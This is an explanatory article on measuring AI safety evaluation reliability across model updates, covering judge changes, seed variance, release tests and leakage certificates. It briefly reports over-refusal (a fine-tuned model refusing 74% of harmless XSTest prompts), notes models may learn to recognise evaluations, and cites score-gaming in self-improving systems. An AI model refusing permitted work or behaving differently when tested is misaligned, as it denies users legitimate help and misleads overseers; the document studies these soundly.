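A model can get a low harmful-compliance rate by recognising harmful requests or by refusing almost everything. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of the second. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, and its average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%.

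The low unsafe rate could be perfectly repeatable, and the new model does produce fewer harmful answers, but it would be wrong to read the score as a sign that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this distinction matters well beyond one model. Across 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, it found that three separate traits, refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, together explain most of the differences between models. An update that mainly makes a model stricter can therefore improve a safety score while leaving the other two traits unchanged.

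Training can also teach a model to recognise evaluations, a constant error that may leave the reliability coefficient high.

The old coefficient's meaning changes again if the developer updates the judge along with the model. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) tested measures scored by GPT-4o audio and two versions of Gemini Flash. Some measures were stable within each model but differed systematically between models. In all three models, 31 measures had a single-run ICC of at least 0.9, but even these needed a separate check of whether the models agreed. High coefficients for both the old and new judges would not show that they apply the same standard.

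### Agreement between versions is not safety

A developer might try to avoid these problems by correlating the two versions' results prompt by prompt. A high correlation may suggest that the evaluation still works, but it does not show that the model has changed little, because the correlation does not change when all of one version's rates are multiplied by the same number.

Another invented model has a harmful-compliance rate of 6%. It complies 50% of the time with 20 of the 200 requests, 10% of the time with another 20, and never with the remaining 160. An update then doubles each probability, to 100%, 20% and 0%.

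| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-compliance rate | 6% | 12% |
| Within-prompt variance | 0.034 | 0.016 |
| ICC over prompts, one run | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The correlation between the true compliance rates before and after the update is exactly 1, even though the model now gives twice as many harmful answers. The ICC has also risen, because the model has become completely consistent on the 20 requests it used to answer half the time. A reader who didn't check the overall compliance rate would take both results as good news.

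If an update doubled the compliance rate of every model in a group, the old and new scores would still correlate perfectly.

A low correlation isn't necessarily a bad sign, either, because an update that removes most old failures and introduces a few new ones would lower both the correlation and the compliance rate.

### What old estimates are good for

Variances from old results are more useful than the old reliability coefficient for planning a new evaluation. Suppose an evaluator has tested four earlier versions of a model and found within-prompt variances between 0.018 and 0.022. The evaluator has good reason to use that range when planning the next evaluation. With a variance of 0.020, five runs on the 200 fixed prompts should give a 95% margin of about 0.9 points. If the new version's variance turns out to be 0.027, the margin will be 1.0 points, slightly wider than planned, and the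 evaluator can calculate it from the new data.

In generalizability theory, this use of old variances is called a decision study. Hardy and colleagues used one to predict that spreading a fixed number of tasks across nine agent benchmarks would give a coefficient of about 0.75 for ranking models, compared with 0.44 if all the tasks came from one benchmark. An evaluator can use such a forecast to choose a design before spending any money on the new model.

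There is also some evidence that noise estimates can carry over as models improve. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten language models that differed only in their random starting weights. The variation between the models' scores stayed fairly constant as the scores rose during training, and Madaan and colleagues suggest their estimates may extend to models trained for longer. But their benchmarks measured ability, and none of the models had received the kind of update that changes refusals.

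The case for reusing estimates of judge noise is even stronger. If the evaluator stored the old model's answers and the judge has not changed, updating the tested model cannot affect how consistently the judge scores those answers. But the estimate may not apply to the new model's answers, because a judge can be less consistent on one model's answers than on another's, as Larsen's judge was.

These are good reasons to use old estimates when deciding how many prompts and repeats to run, but they don't show that the new score is reliable. A planning estimate is provisional, and the evaluator replaces it once the new answers arrive. Someone who cites the old coefficient as evidence that the new score is reliable is using it in place of answers that nobody collected.

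Even a perfectly accurate noise estimate would determine only the width of the interval around the new score. In the example with the leaked requests, the evaluator could know the 1% rate to within less than one point, and the model would still comply with 6% of similar requests.

The old coefficient may also be imprecise, like the one Gringras estimated from five models. Even if variances were stable across four versions, that is a small sample of updates, and the fifth version may involve a different kind of change, such as a move to a new base model. A record of low scores on earlier versions followed by low rates of harm in real use would better support trusting the evaluation again. Such a record would be evidence of validity, which no reliability coefficient provides.

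### Chance in training

Retraining adds variation that tests of a single checkpoint cannot measure, because the same training recipe can produce a different compliance rate with each seed.

Researchers measured how much scores vary between training seeds on tests of ability before they did so on tests of safety. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same data in the same order, with different seeds. The models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on HellaSwag, a common-sense test with about 10,000 questions, and 2.2 points on COPA, which has only 100. Madaan and colleagues observed that this variation was generally well below the 95% interval for one model's score. But their interval figure is about two standard errors, so comparing it with one standard deviation understates the importance of the seed. The standard deviation between seeds was larger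 than one standard error on five of the 14 benchmarks listed, including Big Bench Hard and MATH.

Fine-tuning can be less predictable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same questions. They had spent weeks interpreting score differences between training recipes, all of them smaller than this 7.7-point range. In the low-scoring run, 41% of the answers left out the final line the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so part of the drop may come from failure to follow instructions. All three checkpoints still reasoned in Greek, so chance in training can strongly affect one property without changing another.

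They calculated from a standard deviation of 4.4 points that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power. But that standard deviation is very rough because it comes from only three runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true value could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points.

Fraser and colleagues found that only some conclusions about safety scores held when the seed changed. Fine-tuning on either of two harmless datasets made their Llama and Mistral models substantially more harmful with every seed, and only the size of the increase varied. GPT-4o-mini's harmfulness score fell instead, which they think reflects safeguards in OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The fine-tuned Llama models were also more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only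 one checkpoint could have concluded the opposite. In *HARC*, the main conclusions held for all three training seeds, with little variation in Llama's resistance to attacks. The developers ran the competing methods with only one seed each, so the comparison still includes some unmeasured chance variation.

The most detailed evidence comes from Chang and colleagues, who separated two stages of training. Pretraining builds a base model from a very large body of text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They started with 75 base models, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three models for each dataset differed only in their pretraining seed. They then post-trained every base model twice, changing only the seed, which produced 150 models of 1 billion parameters. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge recorded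 how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

Chang and colleagues then correlated these rates between pairs of models and corrected for attenuation, so that noise from sampling answers would not lower the correlations.

| What differs between the two models | Average correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and data | 0.779 |

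Two models with the same base model failed on nearly the same prompts. Two models with the same data but different pretraining runs differed almost as much as models with different data. A list of prompts that an old version failed on may therefore remain useful if the developer repeats only the post-training, but much less so if the new version has a new base model. Real updates usually change the post-training data as well as the seed, so the correlation between the old and new versions could be lower than 0.984.

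Recording the seed would not solve the problem. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original seed, the resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with each other and with the original, barely more than models from different seeds. Small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations were enough to make the training runs diverge.

For the overall failure rate, however, the choice of pretraining data explained about 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run 32%, and the post-training seed 19%, although all three estimates have wide intervals. Pretraining data had little influence on which prompts a model failed on but a large influence on how many answers were unsafe. As in the doubling example, models that differed only in the post-training seed had almost perfectly correlated results across prompts but different overall rates. A rough calculation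 from the published figures puts the standard deviation of those rates at roughly 2 points.

One model's rate typically differed from the average for its pretraining data by 3.44 points. Averaging three base models, with one post-training seed each, reduced the error to 1.99 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two sets of data using one model from each, the order was the opposite of that given by the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases.

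These figures may not apply directly to a large commercial model. The models tested were small, and their failure rates were far above model A's 6%, which leaves more room for variation. The judge also missed many refusals, so its average failure rate of 52.8% fell to 27.8% after a check against human labels. The pattern of correlations is better supported, since human labels on four of the models also showed closer agreement between models from the same pretraining run.

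### Comparing recipes instead of checkpoints

With five runs each on 200 sampled prompts, the 2-point gap between models A and B had a margin of 2.2 points. That margin applies only to these two checkpoints. A claim that B's training recipe is safer than A's also has to allow for the other checkpoints each recipe could have produced.

Suppose that the true rates of checkpoints from each recipe vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the gap between the two checkpoints is 1.14 points, so the margin for the recipes is

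1.96 × √(1.14² + 1.5² + 1.5²) = 4.7 points

The gap of 2 points is now well within the noise. More prompts and repeats can reduce only the 1.14, so the margin would still be 4.2 points even if both checkpoints were measured perfectly. The developer can reduce it further only by training more checkpoints. The table assumes five runs of each checkpoint and that the recipes differ across prompts in the same way for every seed.

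| Checkpoints from each recipe | Margin for the gap between recipes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 points |
| 3 | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| Unlimited | 1.9 points |

Running five checkpoints once each would give a margin of 2.9 points. That takes the same number of answers as running one checkpoint five times, but four more training runs per recipe, which are usually the expensive part. All these margins treat the 1.5 points as known. With one checkpoint from each recipe, the developer cannot estimate it, and with three, the estimate is so rough that the margin should be wider.

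Retraining a model can also change its score by chance. Two checkpoints from model A's recipe would typically differ by about 2.1 points, so a new seed alone could easily turn a rate of 6% into 3% or 9%. Five runs of each version on the fixed prompts would correctly show that the two checkpoints differ. But if the developer had also changed the training data, those runs alone would not show that the new data caused the improvement.

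Developers can ignore the rates of other checkpoints from the same recipe if they release the checkpoint they tested, but not if they retrain with that recipe and want to release the new checkpoint without testing it.

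## Testing an updated model

Before replacing the current model with an updated one, a developer should run both over the same period, on the same prompts and with the same judge. The current model's old score is a poor baseline because the judge or the serving software may have changed since. A good record of the old evaluation still saves work and helps to identify what caused a difference.

### Recording the incumbent

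Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes what an evaluation covers in five fields. For model A, in the invented evaluation, a developer could fill them in like this:

| Field | Record for model A |
|---|---|
| Object | Weights or version identifier, system prompt, tools, any filter on the answers |
| Population | The 200 harmful requests and the written rule for choosing them |
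| Conditions | Temperature, seeds, length limit, serving software |
| Outcome | Harmful-compliance rate, with the judge's version, instructions and settings |
| Period | Date of every run |

The developer should also store every answer from every run, with the judge's verdict on it, because changes on individual prompts can cancel out in the overall rate.

A company that uses a hosted model may have only a version identifier, and the provider can withdraw the model at any time. If the provider won't freeze a version or explain what changed, Reynolds recommends approving the system only for a narrower use or with conditions.

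### Deciding which evidence still applies

A decision to release a model usually rests on several inferences. For example, a developer may use the score on 200 requests to infer how the model handles similar requests, then use evidence about a filter to infer how many harmful answers reach users. According to Reynolds, the developer must reconsider every inference whose object, conditions or assumptions were changed by an update. The developer can often reuse the definition of the domain, the rule for choosing prompts and the scoring instructions, but needs new evidence about the model's answers if the model has changed materially.

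Evidence about an unchanged part of the system may also stop applying. In one of Reynolds's examples, lawyers catch 90% of the defects in memos drafted by several AI systems. The weaker systems mostly invent citations, which are easy to spot, while the better ones mostly leave out an important case, which is harder to notice. The 90% average would overstate how well the lawyers can check the better systems' work.

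A safety filter could have the same problem. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 6% of harmful requests and the filter blocks 90% of those answers, so 0.6% of requests get a harmful answer past the filter. A candidate gives harmful answers to only 3% of requests, but its answers are subtler and the filter blocks only half of them. Now 1.5% of requests get a harmful answer past the filter, rather than the 0.3% expected from the old block rate. The developer therefore has to test the filter on the candidate's answers. The judge needs a similar check, with a person labeling a sample of those answers.

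An update can put an earlier conclusion in doubt without disproving it, and the question stays open until someone tests the updated system. In Reynolds's constructed example, a law firm finds one defective memo among 200 after review. The upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, below the firm's limit of 3%. That result supports using the current system for that type of request, but it doesn't show whether the system would pass with a later model or database.

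### Running both versions together

It is best to alternate requests between the two versions over several days and shuffle the answers before the judge sees them. The developer can also rescore the incumbent's stored answers. Suppose this gives the following invented results, each an average of five runs on the same 200 prompts:

| Answers | Judge | Harmful-compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, stored | Old version | 6.0% |
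| Incumbent, stored | Current version | 4.4% |
| Incumbent, new | Current version | 4.5% |
| Candidate, new | Current version | 4.9% |

The fair comparison is between the candidate's 4.9% and the incumbent's 4.5%, and that gap is well within the margin of about 1.2 points for five runs of each version. The candidate's apparent 1.1-point improvement on the old record comes from the new judge, which lowers the incumbent's score by 1.6 points on the same answers. The incumbent's stored and new answers get nearly the same score, so there is no sign that the serving software has affected the rate.

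If the old model is no longer available, the developer can still rescore its stored answers. This removes the effect of any change in the judge, but the developer can't separate the effect of any change in the serving software from that of the change in the model.

Repeats also show how often a version disagrees with itself. If the runs are independent, the share of prompts on which two versions get different verdicts is, on average,

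average self-disagreement of the two versions + average squared difference in their compliance rates

The second term compares the two versions' long-run rates on each prompt. For models A and B from the earlier comparison, two runs of A disagree on 4.0% of the prompts and two runs of B on 3.0%, while a run of A and a run of B disagree on 5.4%. Two runs of the same model disagree on 3.5% on average, so only the remaining 1.9 percentage points reflect a real difference between the models. A developer who repeated only A would subtract 4.0% and underestimate that difference.

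### Keeping the final test separate

Prompts that helped the developer choose a candidate can't also provide a fair test of it. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, build this rule into a release procedure:

1. Keep the exact incumbent, and fix the categories, scores and largest acceptable losses in advance.
2. Choose a candidate using development data, then make no further changes to it.
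3. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same new examples.
4. Release the candidate only if it passes a non-inferiority test in every category, and otherwise keep the incumbent.
5. Record the result, including any failure.

If the candidate fails and the developer modifies it, the next test needs new examples, because the old ones have now influenced the choice.

In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues created 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the limit allowed. Testing them all on the same data and releasing any that passed led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Using separate data to choose one candidate before testing it kept the error rate at its 5% target. The simulated candidates were independent, so the error rate would probably rise less with 100 similar checkpoints from one training run. The risk also exists when an AI system helps to improve itself. *Trustworthy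 Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), notes that the scores used to accept an update can rise while correctness on outside tests falls.

The fourth step requires evidence that the candidate is not much worse, which is stricter than finding no evidence of harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate tested on 32 categories with 512 examples in each, where one category had deteriorated slightly more than the limit allowed. A rule that blocked the release only if the harm was statistically significant let the candidate through 99.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority rule. Correcting the first rule for 32 comparisons made it more permissive, because blocking the release then required stronger evidence of harm in a category.

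The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction. A harmful candidate has to pass in every category, including the one that got worse, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing there. But a safe candidate also has to pass in every category, so testing more categories leads to more unnecessary rejections.

These rejections may be common in practice. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, every candidate failed, including some with higher average accuracy than the incumbent. They had only 35 to 37 test examples per digit and allowed a loss of 3 points. Their test subtracts a safety margin from the observed difference. The margin is √(2 ln 20 / n), or about 41 points for 36 examples, and reducing it to 3 points would take about 6,700 examples per category. It is this wide because it allows for any rate of disagreement between the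 two versions. With the 5.4% disagreement between models A and B, a normal approximation would give a 3-point margin with about 160 prompts, though it is less reliable when failures are rare. Zhang and colleagues have not yet certified a language-model update.

Small permitted losses can also add up. If each of five updates may raise the harmful-compliance rate by 1 point, model A's 6% could become 11% without any update breaking the rule. A developer can prevent this by comparing every candidate with the same early version or by setting an absolute limit. An absolute limit is needed in any case because the incumbent may be unsafe. If the incumbent has a known dangerous flaw, keeping it whenever the evidence is weak could be worse than replacing it.

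### Declared change envelopes

Most useful updates are meant to change some of a model's behaviour, so the developer may want to know whether anything changed outside the intended area. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes a test for this, called a declared change envelope.

Before training, the developer writes down a rule that defines the region where behaviour is supposed to change. The developer then publishes a hash of the rule, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the rule later. Without this step, a developer could draw the region around whatever had changed. After training, both versions answer the same inputs from outside the region. Leakage is the share of these inputs on which their decisions differ:

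leakage = P(decisions differ | input is outside the region)

Suppose a developer retrains model A to refuse fraud requests and declares fraud as the region where the update is meant to change behavior. The developer then sends 1,000 other requests to both versions, and 30 verdicts change. The measured leakage is 3%, whether the changes are towards refusal or compliance. No one has to label the correct answers, because the test only compares the two versions' verdicts.

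A test can't certify leakage below the rate at which the unchanged incumbent's decisions vary between runs. Usama and Qadir measured this minimum by rerunning the incumbent with different batches. For multiple-choice decisions, it was between 0.4% and 1.2% across six models. It would be much higher for model A, whose sampled answers to harmful requests get different verdicts 4% of the time. A tolerance of 5% would leave almost no room for real changes in model A.

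The last step is a test that remains valid however often the developer checks the results. A simple version starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each input. For a tolerance of 5% and an expected leakage of about 2%, the multipliers are

- 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, if the decision is unchanged
- 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, if the decision has changed

The developer certifies the update as soon as the score reaches 20. If the true leakage is 5% or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If no decision changes, certification takes 97 inputs, and each changed decision adds about 30. Usama and Qadir average several versions of this score so that the developer doesn't have to guess the leakage in advance.

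Repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence bound would not give the same protection. In the paper's simulation with a tolerance of 2%, recalculating the bound after every five inputs wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit. The test designed for continuous checking wrongly certified 3.3% of them.

### How much real updates leaked

Usama and Qadir used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. Their main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both small and fairly old. They adapted each model to medical questions, legal questions or a new rule for filing news articles using LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that these updates changed were inside the declared region.

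Ordinary accuracy scores did not fully show how many decisions had changed. The medical update to Qwen changed 9.9% of decisions outside medicine, but accuracy there rose by only 1.1 points because most of the gains and losses cancelled out.

Usama and Qadir then added a second goal to the training, which they call anchoring:

training loss = loss on the new task + β × divergence from the incumbent

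The divergence measures how far the candidate's next-token probabilities have moved from the incumbent's on a set of unlabelled prompts, and β sets its weight. The table shows leakage with ordinary training and with β = 1.

| Update | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, anchored | Llama, ordinary | Llama, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
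| News filing | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

None of the ordinary LoRA updates could be certified at 5% leakage. All six anchored updates, some with a larger β, could be certified after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled inputs. Across the other training methods and model sizes, successful certification took a few hundred to a few thousand inputs. The six LoRA results also held when Usama and Qadir retrained the models with new seeds and tested them on held-out questions.

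The news-filing figures overstate the benefit of anchoring. The answer options for news articles always came in the same order, so filing science and technology news under business always meant choosing C instead of D, and the models partly learned to prefer C on other questions too. Shuffling the options alone reduced Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%, and adding anchoring reduced it to 1.8%. With anchoring, Qwen also lost part of its small gain on medical questions.

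### What a leakage certificate leaves out

A certificate shows how often decisions changed outside a region, but not whether the changes were safe. If 5% of model A's verdicts on harmful requests changed from refusal to compliance, its harmful-compliance rate would rise from 6% to 11%. Even an improvement outside the region would count against the update.

An average can also hide a group of inputs on which almost every response changed. Usama and Qadir trained one anchored update to alter particular facts. Its overall leakage on Qwen was 5.3%, yet it changed about 90% of the answers to questions about closely related facts. Harmful requests need their own test because they are probably a small share of ordinary traffic. If they made up 2% of it, an update could change the response to every one of them and still pass a test that allows 5% leakage.

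The study's only direct evidence on refusals comes from 720 unsafe prompts. The medical update changed 1.4% to 2.1% of refusal decisions, compared with a floor of 0.3% to 1.0%. The effect was small, and anchoring did not measurably change it.

The method did not work for open-ended conversation. Usama and Qadir sent 2,000 chat prompts to each model and had a language model judge whether the substance of the answers had changed. Running the unchanged incumbent in different batches altered the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's answers and 11.4% of Llama's. Ordinary updates altered 40% to 51% and anchored ones 23% to 40%, so no update could be certified at 5% or even 10%. Usama and Qadir did not check the judge against human labels, so some of the apparent changes may be the judge's errors.

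Chat answers can differ in substance without differing in safety, so a narrower decision, such as whether the model complied, might have a lower floor, as the refusal results suggest. The developer would still need to check that the judge makes this decision accurately.

Leakage also adds up over successive updates. After four ordinary updates, 19.0% of Qwen's decisions outside all the declared regions differed from the original model's, compared with 4.3% after four anchored updates. If each certificate allows 5% leakage, the guaranteed limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer rules out any amount of change.

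### Other ways to certify an update

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, derives a limit on how much worse an updated model can be overall than the current one. If the two versions give the same answer to a question, they are either both right or both wrong. Their error rates therefore can't differ by more than the share of questions on which they disagree. If that share is below the increase in error the developer will accept, the developer can approve the update without labelling any answers. Otherwise, people label only the cases where the versions disagree.

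In tests on classification tasks, this method certified 56% of harmless updates with no labels. The remaining audits took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every sampled case. Balachandran warns that the decision to label a case must not depend on its outcome. Labelling cases because users complained about them, for instance, would bias the result.

The method is a poor fit for updates meant to change many decisions. Usama and Qadir's news-filing update changed 23.7% of Qwen's decisions inside a region that made up 8.9% of the questions. Total disagreement would therefore have been at least 2.1% even without leakage, which exceeds a 2% tolerance. Labelling the disagreements could still show whether the new version was worse, but not whether the changes stayed inside the intended region.

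Balachandran also excludes open-ended answers scored by a judge, because two models can both comply with a request while only one gives dangerous help. The category tests from Zhang and colleagues can use such scores, but they need a scored answer from both model versions for every prompt. These tests most closely match a safety evaluation that reports a harmful-compliance rate for each category. A developer who also wants to limit side effects could add a leakage test for ordinary tasks.

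*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for certifying a range of possible updates before training. The method searches for a region around the current model's weights in which every model keeps a stated property, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. If training moves the weights outside the region, the method moves them back inside. Developers might then not need to retest that property after each update, but the certificate doesn't cover properties they didn't specify. The region may also be too small to contain a useful update.

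### Rules on changes specified in advance

Some regulators already allow developers to declare changes in advance. According to Usama and Qadir's summary of the EU AI Act, a change that results from a system's learning doesn't require a new conformity assessment if the original assessment covered it. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices describe future modifications in a "predetermined change control plan".

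The EU requires conformity assessments for high-risk AI systems, and the US plans apply to medical devices, so an ordinary chatbot would usually fall outside both rules. The EU exemption also concerns changes that come from learning, so it may not cover a new version that a developer trains separately.

Usama and Qadir argue that both rules assume there is evidence that an update changed behaviour only where the developer said it would. A leakage certificate could provide some of that evidence, but a regulator would also need to know whether the intended change is safe. Balachandran notes that the EU Act also requires monitoring high-risk systems after release and keeping logs, and suggests that a record of each update test could help meet both duties.

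### What to rerun after each kind of update

Reynolds's rule also applies when the weights stay the same. A new system prompt can change every answer, while a new judge changes only the scores. If several parts change at once, the developer should test the complete new system, then change one part at a time if it needs to know which one caused a difference.

| What changed | What the developer can usually reuse | What to rerun |
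|---|---|---|
| Weights | Domain definition, scoring instructions, noise estimates for planning | Several runs of both versions; new prompts if training may have included the old ones; human checks of the judge and tests of any filter on the candidate's answers |
| System prompt | Domain definition, prompts, scoring instructions | All prompts with the old and new system prompts; harmless requests, to detect excessive refusal |
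| Tools | Scoring instructions for text answers | Tasks in which the model could use the tools; a sample of text-only prompts, because tool descriptions can affect those answers too |
| Judge | All stored answers | Scoring of the stored answers from every version under comparison; checks against human labels; repeated scoring to measure the new judge's consistency |
| Serving software | Prompts, judge, stored answers | Repeats of the unchanged model to measure its score and self-disagreement; the full evaluation if the score moves by more than repeat noise |
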